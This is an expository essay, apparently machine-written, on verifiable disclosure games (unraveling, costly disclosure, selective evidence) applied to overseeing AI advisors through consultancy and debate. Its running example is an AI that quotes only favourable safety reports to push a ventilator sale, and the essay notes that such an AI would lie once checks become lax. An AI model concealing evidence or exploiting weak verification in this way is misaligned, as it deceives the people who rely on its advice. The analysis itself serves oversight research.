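# When one AI advisor's verifiable disclosure is enough, and when an opponent is needed

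## The disclosure game: an advisor who can hide but cannot lie

A disclosure game is a model of advice between two parties who want different things. The advisor knows facts that bear on a decision. The judge makes the decision and can check whatever the advisor shows, but cannot see what it leaves out. Economists developed the model in the early 1980s, largely with sellers and buyers in mind. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows one furnace costing less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer still has to wonder how the furnace compares with the competitors left off it.

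The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a hospital must decide whether to buy a ventilator. The regulatory file runs to thousands of pages, and the purchasing officer has no time to read it. An AI system that has read the whole file advises her, but the manufacturer supplies the system and has trained it to win sales. The officer can check any passage the AI quotes against the file, but she cannot search for passages it did not quote. The file contains reports of three safety tests. The ventilator passed the first two and failed the third. What will the AI show her, and what should she conclude if it shows her two reports?

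Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested almost exactly this arrangement in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Experts who had read the stories argued for an answer and could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so the judge knew they were verbatim. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and one round of argument could reveal at most 1.8% of that.

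### Who knows what, and who moves when

Economists call the advisor the "sender" and the judge the "receiver", while computer scientists call them the "prover" and the "verifier". Titova and Zhang (2025) describe the game in four steps in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*.

1. The advisor learns the state of the world, meaning everything that matters for the decision. In the hospital's case the state is the list of three test results, so there are eight possible states. The judge knows only how likely each one is.
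2. The advisor chooses a message and sends it.
3. The judge sees the message, but not the state, and acts.
4. Both collect their payoffs. The advisor's depends only on what the judge did: the manufacturer profits from a sale whether or not the ventilator works. The judge's depends on the action and the state together, since she wants to buy a good machine and turn down a bad one.

The judge also knows what the advisor is after. She is under no illusion that the AI is neutral.

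A restriction on the second step makes this a disclosure game. A message is a set of states, and by sending it the advisor claims that the true state is in that set. The message is verifiable if the advisor can send it only when that claim is true, so the set must contain the true state, though it may contain others. If the AI shows only the first two test reports, two states remain possible, because the ventilator could have passed or failed the third test. Showing no reports leaves all eight states possible, and showing all three leaves one. The AI cannot produce a passing report for the third test, because the officer would open the page and find a failure.

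This abstract version gives the advisor slightly more freedom than a real file would, because the advisor can prove that "at least two tests were passes" without revealing which two. An AI that works by quotation can only reveal or withhold reports. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the quoting version, in which the advisor holds a stock of evidence and may disclose any part of it, as a lawyer does with exhibits or a car dealer with selling points. That model relies on the strong assumption that the judge knows what the advisor could have shown. An officer who knows that regulators require three tests will notice that one is missing, but an officer who has never heard of the third test will not.

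Both versions also let the advisor reveal everything. A tight limit on quotation removes that option, at least for a while. Michael and colleagues point out that their experts could have revealed the whole story given unlimited rounds, and they penalized judges slightly for each extra round partly to prevent this.

### Lying and concealing

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message as a lie if its accepted meaning is a set of states that excludes the real one. A message is true if the set includes the real state, and it is the whole truth if the set includes nothing else. When the AI shows the two passing reports and withholds the failure, its message is therefore true but not the whole truth. People commonly call this a "lie of omission", a phrase Sobel declines to use. It is concealment, which the game permits.

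Deception differs from lying because it depends on what the judge comes to believe. In Sobel's sense, an advisor deceives when its message leaves the judge with beliefs further from the truth than some other message it could have sent. An advisor can therefore deceive without saying anything false, as the AI does if the officer ends up more confident in the ventilator than she would have been after seeing the full file.

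Sobel models the inability to lie as a penalty. The advisor receives its ordinary payoff if its message is true, and that payoff minus K if the message is false, with K so large that no advisor would ever choose to lie. "Cannot lie" is thus an assumption about checking and its consequences, not about the advisor's character. The manufacturer's AI may have no scruples, but it sticks to real quotations because the officer opens the page and a fake one would lose the sale. If she checks one quotation in twenty, or finds a fake and does nothing, the penalty the AI can expect shrinks, and once it falls below the gain from lying, the AI does better by lying.

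The assumption also covers only the part of a message that someone can check. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater's turn ran to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be certified quotation. The rest was uncertified argument. The hospital's AI can likewise quote two reports accurately and then claim that the third test is a formality. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of even truthful evidence can shape how an overseer reads it, so that she verifies the right proposition but still accepts an interpretation that someone chose for her. The basic disclosure game leaves out framing, because its judge treats a message as the set of states it leaves open, however the advisor words it.

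### Two neighbouring models: cheap talk and commitment

When the judge can't check what the advisor says, the advisor's statements are cheap talk, meaning the advisor can make any of them without penalty, whatever the truth is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that a biased advisor in this position reports only a rough range in which the truth lies. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a small example of why exact reports fail. The true quantity is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The judge wants to pick a number that matches it, and the advisor wants her to pick a number 3/16 higher. If she believed every report, an advisor who knew the quantity was 0 would want her to pick 3/16. An honest report would miss that target by 3/16, while a report of 1/4 would miss it by only 1/16, so the advisor would exaggerate and the judge could not trust exact reports. Vaguer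 reports can sometimes remain credible. But when there are only two actions and the advisor wants the same one whatever the truth, no report is credible. If some phrase persuaded the officer to buy, the AI would use it about every ventilator, good or bad.

Under commitment, the advisor instead chooses a test before knowing how it will come out, the judge sees which test it chose, and the result becomes public whatever it is. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires a report of the full outcome, so the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal it and can influence the judge only through the design of the investigation.

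The hospital's case is closest to the game with verifiable messages, though it also involves a good deal of cheap talk. The AI reads the file before picking its quotations, and nothing obliges it to report what it found. Its developers settle how it will behave before it opens the file, which could count as a commitment. But the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows which test the prosecutor picked, whereas the officer does not know how the AI selects its quotations, so the commitment gives her no reason to trust the selection.

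### Beliefs, and what counts as an equilibrium

To compare the three models one has to say how a judge learns. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before the advisor says anything, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule takes her from one to the other. For a message g and a defendant who may be guilty,

P(guilty | g) = P(g | guilty) × P(guilty) / P(g),

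where P(g) is the overall probability of the message, counting guilty and innocent defendants together.

In the prosecutor example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation that returns the result g for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Thus 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants (three sevenths of 70) get g, and the posterior probability of guilt after g is 30/60, or one half. A judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence will convict all 60, even though the judge knows that half of them are innocent.

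An *equilibrium* of the disclosure game consists of a plan for the advisor, a plan for the judge and the judge's beliefs, which together meet the conditions in *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024). In every state, the advisor sends the message that serves it best, given how the judge will respond. After every message, the judge takes the action that is best given her beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the advisor's plan by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, and they never give weight to a state that the message has ruled out.

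Cheap talk in the same courtroom shows how the test works. Suppose the prosecutor now knows the truth but cannot prove it. If the prosecutor says "guilty" only of guilty defendants and the judge believes it, her beliefs are correct and her verdicts are right. But the prosecutor would do better to say "guilty" of innocent defendants too, so this is not an equilibrium. Now suppose the prosecutor says "guilty" of everyone, and the judge ignores it and acquits everyone on her prior. Neither can gain by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium. Theorists call it babbling, because the judge learns nothing from what the prosecutor says.

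Bayes' rule does not apply to a message the judge never expected to receive, because the rule divides by the message's probability, which is zero. After such a message, she may believe anything the evidence allows. An officer who expected three test reports and gets two may assume the third is favorable or unfavorable, but she cannot believe that the ventilator failed the first test when she has the report showing it passed. A skeptical judge assumes the worst, and much of the theory of disclosure relies on her being free to do so.

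We can compare the three models using Kamenica and Gentzkow's numbers, in which 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. With cheap talk, the judge convicts nobody and is right about 70 defendants. With the committed investigation, she convicts 60, twice as many as under full information, but is still right about only 70 (the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits). With verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor knows the truth and holds proof that the judge can check. The prosecutor proves guilt in 30 cases and has no proof of guilt in the other 70, and the judge is right every time. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) fits all three models into one game of this kind and derives the same pattern. When nothing binds the advisor in advance, the judge learns everything if messages are verifiable and nothing if they are not. Under full commitment,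 she learns part of the truth in both cases.

But the perfect record depends on there being only two states. Titova and Zhang prove that if the judge still has two actions but the state can vary continuously, as the strength of a case might, the game with verifiable messages also has an equilibrium in which the advisor does as well as it would with commitment. So the judge may not learn the whole truth even if it can check what the advisor says.

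### One advisor or two

One advisor is enough when its own interest drives it to show everything relevant. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classical account of when this happens in 1981, and economists call the result *unraveling*. As Ali and colleagues summarise the logic, the judge assumes the worst about anything the advisor conceals, so the advisor gains nothing by concealing it. This result depends heavily on certain assumptions. Another question is what changes if the officer brings in an opponent, a second advisor, perhaps supplied by a rival manufacturer, that gains when the first one loses.

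In research on AI oversight, the arrangement in which a single advisor argues for one answer before the judge is called *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in this position. Experimenters use consultancy as the baseline for more elaborate arrangements, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) does. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, gave their consultant the right answer to defend half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so that the judge could infer nothing from the side it took. In *debate*, two advisors with access to the same material defend opposing answers before the same judge, so each has reason to quote passages that the other would rather leave out.

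## Unraveling: why silence gives one advisor away

The case for relying on a single advisor rests on an argument that four economists developed between 1978 and 1981. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, began with markets where buyers cannot tell good from bad and so pay a price that reflects average quality. Sellers whose goods are better than average are underpaid and may leave. Viscusi found that if sellers can certify their quality, certification "unravels from the top down". The best sellers certify first, which lowers the average among the rest and gives the next best a reason to certify too. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart studied disclosure in takeover bids in 1980. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, then generalized their result to a monopolist who will never deal with the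 buyer again, so the result does not depend on competition or reputation. Paul Milgrom published the fourth version the same year.

### A number from 1 to 5

Suppose the advisor knows a whole number from 1 to 5, and the judge considers all five equally likely. The advisor can prove its number or say nothing. The judge wants her guess to be close to the number, so she then guesses the average of the numbers she still considers possible. The advisor wants her guess to be as high as possible.

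If the judge reads nothing into silence, she guesses 3 when the advisor stays silent. An advisor with a 4 or a 5 can beat that by proving its number. But then silence can come only from an advisor with a 1, 2 or 3, so the judge should guess 2. Now an advisor with a 3 does better to prove it. That leaves 1 and 2, whose average is 1.5, so an advisor with a 2 proves it as well. The judge can then infer from silence that the number is 1. An advisor with a 1 can keep quiet or prove its number, and the judge learns the truth either way.

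These steps take place in the parties' reasoning. The advisor sends only one message, and both parties can work out beforehand how the judge will interpret it.

A true but vague statement doesn't help the advisor, because a skeptical judge assumes the lowest number consistent with it. Grossman's example is a seller with a box that could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Similarly, a judge who hears that the number is 2, 4 or 5 should guess 2, since an advisor with a 4 or a 5 would have proved it.

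So there is an equilibrium in which the judge learns everything, and this game has none in which she learns less. Economists call an advisor that holds particular facts a *type*, so the game has five types. They call a group of types that send the same message a *pool*. If a pool contained two or more types, the judge's guess would be an average of their numbers, which is lower than the highest number in the pool. The type with that number would do better to prove it, so no such pool can exist in equilibrium.

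Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a different proof, for a salesman whose customer decides how much to buy. Applied to the numbers, it goes as follows. Let g(n) be the guess that an advisor with number n obtains in equilibrium. The advisor can always prove n, so it never settles for less:

g(n) ≥ n for every n.

But a judge who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so her guesses must have the same average as the numbers themselves:

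[g(1) + g(2) + g(3) + g(4) + g(5)] / 5 = (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3.

If an advisor with a 1 got a guess of 2, some other type would get a guess below its own number, and that type would disclose instead. Only g(n) = n satisfies both conditions.

Milgrom derives the judge's attitude, which he calls "extreme skepticism", rather than assuming that she is suspicious by temperament. He requires only that she act on what she believes after every message. Without that requirement, there would be another equilibrium, in which the judge resolves to guess 3 whatever she sees and the advisor never proves anything. Milgrom rejects it as unnatural, because a judge who has just seen proof of a 5 has no reason to guess 3.

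The hospital's purchasing officer can reason in the same way. Suppose she knows that regulators require three safety tests and that the AI has read all three reports. Suppose also that she would order more ventilators with each additional pass. If the AI shows her only two passing reports, she should conclude that the ventilator failed the third test, because the AI would have shown her a third pass if it had one, so the manufacturer gains nothing by hiding the failure.

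### What the argument needs

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and call them "often strong". Some concern competition between sellers and differences among buyers, so they don't apply with one advisor and one judge. Each of the others is still needed for a particular step in the argument.

The judge must know that the advisor is informed. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If he might not have counted them, his silence could mean that he has nothing to report, and buyers could no longer infer from it that the box is nearly empty. Milgrom acknowledges that his model makes a strong assumption here, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts that the salesman chooses to report.

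The advisor must also be able to prove what it knows. An advisor with a 4 but no documents to prove it has to stay in the silent pool, so the average after silence never falls to 1. Some knowledge is hard to prove. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain a contribution to the study of ulcers only by giving the patient years of medical training. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but nobody can check that.

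Proving a number must reduce the advisor's payoff by little or nothing, because the gain from disclosing shrinks as the unraveling proceeds. An advisor with a 5 gains two points by leaving a pool that the judge reads as 3, but an advisor with a 2 gains only half a point by leaving one that she reads as 1.5. If proof reduces the payoff by more than half a point, the last step fails, and an advisor with a 2 stays silent, just like an advisor with a 1.

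The judge needs to know what the advisor wants. If it might prefer a low guess, she cannot tell whether a silent advisor is hiding a 1 or a 5, so she can no longer "assume the worst". In the numbers game the advisor also wants the same thing whatever the facts are, since every type would like to pass for a 5, but this part of the assumption is stronger than necessary.

Finally, the judge has to infer from silence that the advisor is hiding a low number. If a naive judge keeps guessing 3 after silence, an advisor with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent, and one with a 3 has no reason to disclose it. Even a skeptical judge must know the range of possibilities, as Grossman's buyers do from the size of the box. Dranove and Jin point out that sellers may hide their ratings if customers don't know that ratings exist. Their example is restaurants, which did not usually disclose their hygiene reports until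 regulators made them.

Dranove and Jin also list the assumption that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality. In the numbers game, this means that a higher number always leads to a higher guess. Suppose instead that the judge only approves or rejects, and that she approves whenever the average of the numbers she considers possible is at least 3. If every type stays silent, the average is exactly 3 and she approves, even when the number is a 1 or a 2. An advisor with a 5 gains nothing by proving it, so the unraveling never starts. There is also a skeptical equilibrium, in which she reads silence as a 1 and rejects it, advisors with a 3, 4 or 5 prove their numbers, and she makes no mistakes. But the unraveling argument doesn't rule out the silent equilibrium. Titova and Zhang also considered a yes-or-no decision, and found equilibria that serve the advisor as well as commitment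 would. Milgrom's model avoids the problem because his customer chooses a quantity, and buys a little more whenever her beliefs about quality improve.

Ali and colleagues separate the two parts of the argument for this reason. The worst-case reading explains why a fully revealing equilibrium exists. Showing that every equilibrium is fully revealing requires the stronger premise that each pool contains some type that would strictly gain by leaving. That premise can fail even when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose a buyer, acting as the advisor, can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves that it is worth $80 to her, the monopolist charges $80 and she gains nothing from the purchase. Full disclosure therefore never makes her strictly better off. Ali and colleagues prove that in such settings the outcome can be almost anything from complete silence to full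 revelation. Any result the buyer could have reached by committing to a test in advance can also be reached, at least approximately, in some equilibrium of the disclosure game.

When the premises hold, a second advisor has nothing left to reveal. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts concluded that competition between advisors may be unnecessary for full information if the judge is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the advisor's preferences. These conditions are demanding. The judge doesn't need to know how the third safety test came out, but she does need to know that there was a third test, that the AI has read the report, and that its supplier wants the sale. Milgrom and Roberts also studied several advisors before judges who lack this sophistication or knowledge.

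### When the advisor's aim depends on the facts

Many advisors want the judge's estimate to be somewhat higher than the truth, or higher in some circumstances and lower in others, rather than as high as possible. Seidmann and Winter's *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (1997) showed that unraveling still occurs in many such cases, including every game that meets the conditions Crawford and Sobel placed on preferences in their model of cheap talk.

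In Wolitzky's cheap-talk example, the advisor wants the judge to pick a number 3/16 above the true quantity. An advisor that knows the quantity is 0 would like the judge to believe it is 1/4, but not 1/2 or 3/4, which would overshoot its target by too much. Now suppose that the advisor can prove the quantity, and that the judge reads every vague message as the lowest quantity it leaves open. No advisor wants the judge to believe the quantity is lower than it is, so none gains by being vague. If advisors with different quantities did send the same vague message, the judge would pick a number below the highest of those quantities. The advisor with the highest quantity wants a number above it, so it would prove its quantity instead.

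The worst case can be in the middle of the scale. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, describes a patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis before authorizing surgery. Both want more intrusive surgery for a more serious condition, but the patient wants more surgery than the doctor does if the condition is mild, and less if it is serious. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 5 and the patient would choose surgery to match it, whereas the doctor would prefer surgery of degree 1 for a condition of 2 and degree 5 for a condition of 4. If the patient read a vague diagnosis as a 1, a doctor who found a 2 would be vague on purpose, and if the patient read it as a 5, so would a doctor who found a 4. But if the patient reads it as a 3, where the two agree, the doctor never gains by holding back, because the doctor never wants the condition to seem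 more moderate than it is.

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, turn this search for the right reading into a general method. They draw each type as a point, with an arrow from one type to another if the first would rather be mistaken for the second than have the judge learn the truth. In the numbers game, arrows run from each number to every higher one. In Wolitzky's example they run from each quantity to the next one up, and in the doctor's case from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 5. Among the types that a message leaves open, a *worst-case type* is one that none of the others wants to pass for, so no arrow from any of them points to it. If the judge attributes the message to that type, no type that could have sent it gains from sending it.

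Every finite set of types has a worst-case type exactly when the arrows never form a cycle. If a finite set had no worst-case type, every type in it would have an arrow pointing to it from another member. We could then keep following arrows backwards, and because the set is finite, we would eventually return to a type we had already visited, which completes a cycle.

Hagenbach and colleagues identify preferences that rule cycles out. The simplest case is the numbers game, where everyone wants to seem higher. Cycles are also ruled out when the gain from seeming higher grows with the truth. This condition covers some advisors who want to pull the judge's choice toward the middle. Suppose the truth is a whole number from 1 to 5 and the judge wants to match it, while the advisor wants the judge to choose 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4, respectively. An advisor with a 1 wants to pass for a 2, and an advisor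 with a 5 wants to pass for a 4, but there is no cycle, so the judge can still read each vague message in a way that deters it.

### How much proof is enough

The arrows also show how much the advisor has to be able to prove. Mathis studies advisors that can document only part of what they know, and finds that full revelation is possible if and only if two conditions hold. Every message must have a worst-case reading, and each type must have a message of its own that excludes all the types that would like to pass for it, though not necessarily any others.

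An advisor with a 4 therefore needs to prove only "at least 4". An advisor with a 5 could prove the same thing, but has no wish to pass for a 4. If advisors could prove only upper limits, such as "at most 4", their proof would be useless. An advisor with a 1 could truthfully send that message too, and would want to if the judge took it to mean 4. Since advisors with lower numbers could copy any message from those with higher numbers, the judge would learn nothing and guess 3 every time.

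A limit on how much the advisor may show can also break the second condition. Mathis cites a model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty in which the advisor sees several results, each high or low, and can disclose only one of them. The ventilator's three tests allow eight possible states but only six single reports, or seven messages if silence counts. Because each state can't have its own message, the officer cannot learn the full record from one report, however skeptical she is.

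Sometimes the judge can fix the problem by choosing which documents to ask for. A seller who worries that a buyer will overstate his budget can ask him to post a bond for the amount he claims. The buyer cannot post money he doesn't have, so the bond proves that his budget is at least that large. Mathis also mentions a creditor who tells a court that the debtor paid with a bad check. The court can ask the creditor for the bank's notice that the check bounced, and count it against him if he doesn't produce it.

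### When no skeptical reading works

Suppose there are three possible truths, A, B and C, and the judge must pick one. The advisor can prove the truth without any effort, and the judge knows which answer the advisor wants in each case. The advisor gains 1 if she picks B when the truth is A, C when the truth is B, or A when the truth is C. Otherwise it gains nothing. The advisor's preferences therefore form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A.

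No equilibrium of this game is fully revealing, because however the judge interprets silence, some advisor will use it to hide the truth. If she takes it to mean A, an advisor that knows the truth is C will stay silent. If she takes it to mean B, an advisor that knows the truth is A will, and if she takes it to mean C, an advisor that knows the truth is B will. Picking at random doesn't help, because each answer she might pick is one that an advisor wants when the truth is something else, and that advisor would rather take the chance than prove the truth and gain nothing.

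The judge would do better if the advisor had fewer messages to choose from. Suppose a rule required the advisor to exclude at least one of the three possibilities. The message "not A" leaves B and C open. Only type A wants to pass for B, and the message excludes A, so the judge can safely read it as B. By the same reasoning, the judge can read "not B" as C and "not C" as A. Every permitted message now has a worst-case reading, and full revelation is possible again. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example in which adding one vague message destroys a fully revealing equilibrium of this kind. Extra messages do not cause this problem when there are no cycles.

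The difference seems to affect real people too. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet report in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* that judges did better, and advisors worse, in games without a cycle than in games with one.

A cycle does not always defeat the judge, because she may have a response that every type dislikes. Hagenbach and colleagues describe an advisor who favors one of two policies and a judge who doesn't know which. A hospital choosing between two ventilators, X and Y, could face the same problem if the AI's supplier sold both but earned more on one. If the file favors the model that earns the supplier more, the AI has no reason to hide it. But an AI that is pushing X when the file favors Y would like to pass for one that is pushing Y when the file favors X, and vice versa, so silence has no worst-case type.

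But the officer could respond to silence by buying neither model. This deters silence if the supplier would rather sell the less profitable model than sell nothing. The threat is credible only if, when she has no idea which model is better, she is at least as willing to buy neither as to pick one at random. If either condition fails, full revelation is impossible. At best, she then learns the truth when the file favors the more profitable model and hears nothing when it favors the other.

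## When one advisor can still hide: ignorance, cost, selection and unknown aims

Unraveling can also stop in games without a cycle, where the advisor always wants a higher guess and the judge reasons correctly. The advisor may know nothing and be unable to prove it. It may have to pay to disclose, or it may hold more evidence than it can show. Or the judge may not know which way the advisor wants to push her guess.

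The size of these effects is easiest to calculate if the advisor's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, instead of a whole number from 1 to 5. The rest of the game stays the same, so the judge guesses 1/2 before she hears anything.

### An advisor that may know nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the price of their firm but not its future earnings. One answer is that shareholders don't know whether a manager has a forecast to release. Managers without a forecast cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with a bad forecast can pretend the same.

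Suppose the advisor is ignorant 25% of the time. If every advisor stayed silent, the judge would guess 1/2, so informed advisors with higher values would prove them. That lowers her guess after silence to 0.35, and advisors with values between 0.35 and 0.5 then do better by proving theirs too. In the game with five numbers, steps like these continued until the guess reached the lowest number. Here the next step lowers the guess only to 0.334, and it settles at 1/3. Ignorant advisors always stay silent, and because the true values in their cases average 1/2, they raise the judge's guess for the informed advisors who also stay silent.

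To find the stopping point in general, let q be the probability that the advisor is ignorant, and suppose that informed advisors disclose every value from some threshold t upwards. Silence then comes from an ignorant advisor with probability q, and from an informed advisor hiding a value below t with probability (1 − q)t. The values average 1/2 in the first case and t/2 in the second, so the judge's belief after silence is

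s(t) = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

An advisor whose value is exactly t must do equally well by disclosing, which gets it a guess of t, and by staying silent, which gets it a guess of s(t). Setting s(t) = t and solving gives

t = √q / (1 + √q).

When q is 0.25, t is 1/3. We can check this with 100 advisors. Of these, 25 are ignorant, and their values average 1/2. Of the 75 informed advisors, 25 have values below 1/3, and those values average 1/6. These two groups of 25 stay silent, and their values together average 1/3, so an informed advisor gains by disclosing only if its value is above 1/3.

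The hidden range shrinks slowly as ignorance becomes rarer, because it depends on the square root of q. If 4% of advisors are ignorant, the informed ones still hide the lowest sixth of values, and if one in 10,000 is ignorant, they still hide roughly the lowest 1%.

The judge cannot do better by treating silence more harshly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that, with a single advisor, the judge's belief after silence first falls and then rises as the threshold rises, and is lowest where it equals the threshold. An equilibrium judge therefore already holds the most pessimistic belief that any threshold could justify. This hurts advisors who really are ignorant. When q is 0.25, the judge guesses 1/3 for every silent advisor, though the right guess is 1/2 for the ignorant ones and the values being hidden average 1/6.

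Bad news from elsewhere can expose an advisor that has been hiding something. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model and pointed out that managers may speak up after investors independently learn bad news, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. Suppose that 25% of advisors are ignorant, that the advisor stays silent, and that the judge then learns from another source that the value is at most 0.3. The same game now repeats on a smaller scale, and an informed advisor discloses any value above 0.1. An advisor with a value of 0.2 stayed silent when the judge's estimate after silence was 1/3, but now it proves its value, and the judge can tell that it had the proof all along.

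The hospital's purchasing officer faces this problem if the AI tells her it found no report of a third safety test. An AI that searched the file badly might say this honestly, but an AI that found the failed test could say it too. A tamper-proof log of the pages the AI opened would help her, because an ignorant advisor could use it to prove its ignorance. She would then guess 1/2 for that advisor rather than 1/3. Once the ignorant advisors were no longer among the silent ones, unraveling would be complete among the rest.

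The judge's expectations about the advisor's evidence matter beyond this all-or-nothing case. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) allows the advisor to hold any collection of evidence and to show part of it. A prosecutor, for example, might have DNA, witnesses, both or neither. In Rappoport's sense, one judge expects "more evidence" than another if, whenever one type of advisor could imitate another by leaving something out, she gives relatively more weight to the better-equipped type. Rappoport proves that such a judge responds less favorably to every message the advisor could send, whatever she cares about and whatever the hidden evidence would have shown. Conversely, a judge who is more skeptical than another in all these cases must expect more evidence. These games usually have several equilibria, and both results concern the one that is best for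 the judge.

Rappoport connects this to the "CSI effect", citing a study in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. A prosecutor would therefore prefer jurors who expect little forensic work. The maker of an AI advisor has a similar reason to play down how much of the file its system has read, since an officer who believes the AI read the whole file will think worse of a ventilator when she sees only two reports.

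Rappoport also considers whether the judge should ask for an early report while the advisor is still collecting evidence, as an investor might ask an entrepreneur. If the final evidence already reveals which investigations came before it, an early report is useless to every investor, whatever her preferences and prior beliefs. For example, test results for a prototype show that the entrepreneur first built one. If the final evidence doesn't reveal the earlier investigations, at least some investors gain by asking early.

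### When disclosure has a price

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied advisors who certainly have the information but lose something by disclosing it. Examples from Kartik and colleagues include a firm in a lawsuit that must pay attorneys to sort and redact its documents, and a drinks company that may give competitors its recipe by publishing its ingredients. A ventilator maker could face the same problem if the report that proves a test result also shows rivals how the pump works.

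Let the cost be c, measured on the same scale as the guess. If advisors with values below t stay silent, the hidden values average t/2, and that is what the judge guesses. An advisor at the threshold gets t − c from disclosure and t/2 from silence. These are equal when

t = 2c.

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the advisor hides every value below 0.2, and the judge guesses 0.1 when the advisor is silent. If the value is 0.15, disclosing it would leave the advisor with only 0.05 after the cost, so it stays silent and accepts the guess of 0.1. If the cost is 0.5 or more, the advisor never discloses.

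The judge is better off here than when the advisor may be ignorant. She knows that a silent advisor has a value below 0.2, so her guess is never off by more than 0.1. When a quarter of advisors are ignorant, she guesses 1/3 after silence, and the truth may be anything from 0 to 1.

Cost also affects whether the advisor benefits from being able to disclose. The judge's guesses are right on average, so they average 1/2 over all cases, however much the advisor reveals. Disclosure raises her guess for some types and lowers it for others without changing the average, and each disclosure uses up c. With a cost of 0.1, advisors disclose in 80% of cases and lose 0.08 on average. Before learning their values, they would all be better off if none of them could prove anything. Kartik and colleagues note that with other distributions the same cost can support several equilibrium thresholds. If the judge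 expects more advisors to hide, she guesses higher when an advisor is silent, which makes hiding worthwhile for more advisors. Of these equilibria, the advisor prefers the one with the least disclosure and the judge prefers the one with the most.

Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect. In January 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury over 11 years. Such a penalty is a negative cost in the model, and the condition t − c = s(t) covers costs, penalties and ignorance together. When 25% of advisors are ignorant, the threshold is 0.33 if disclosure is free. It rises to 0.44 with a disclosure cost of 0.1 and falls to 0.24 with a penalty of 0.1 for concealment.

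Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat ignorance as a disclosure cost. Each advisor has a cost that only it knows, and an advisor without evidence is like one with an infinite cost. An advisor discloses if its value exceeds the judge's guess after silence by at least its cost, so the judge cannot tell whether a silent advisor has a low value or a high cost. The model also explains why some managers volunteer bad news. If they all had the same, publicly known cost, none would disclose news below a certain threshold. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, a substantial share of which were negative surprises, and estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely.

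They also show that a disclosure cost need not stop unraveling, contrary to a common belief. The cost matters less when silence could conceal a disastrous loss. Under the uniform distribution, the gain from leaving the silent pool shrinks with the pool until it falls below the cost. But suppose the advisor knows the size of a loss that has no upper limit, and that losses above any given level exceed it by 5 on average. An advisor at the edge of any silent pool then gains 5 by proving its loss, so a cost of 3 doesn't deter any advisor from disclosing.

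### The best items from a large stock

An advisor can also mislead without staying silent. Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who has N pieces of evidence but can present only K, and showed that in one equilibrium he presents the K most favorable. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model. In its version, the advisor knows the truth and sees N test results, each an imperfect sign of it. The judge knows N and K, and knows that she is seeing a selection.

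Suppose a claim, such as "this ventilator is reliable", is as likely to be true as false. Each test favors the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. If the advisor has run one test and the judge sees a favorable result, then by Bayes' rule her posterior probability that the claim is true is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 66.7%.

Suppose the advisor has run ten tests and shows the judge one favorable result. She must ask how likely an advisor is to have at least one favorable result. If the claim is true, the probability is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, which is almost exactly 1. If the claim is false, it is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 0.994. Her posterior is therefore 1/(1 + 0.994), or about 50.2%, so she has learned almost nothing, even though the result is genuine and she has checked it.

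| Tests the advisor has run | Judge's belief after one favorable result | Judge's belief after none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 25% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 52% | 0.4% |
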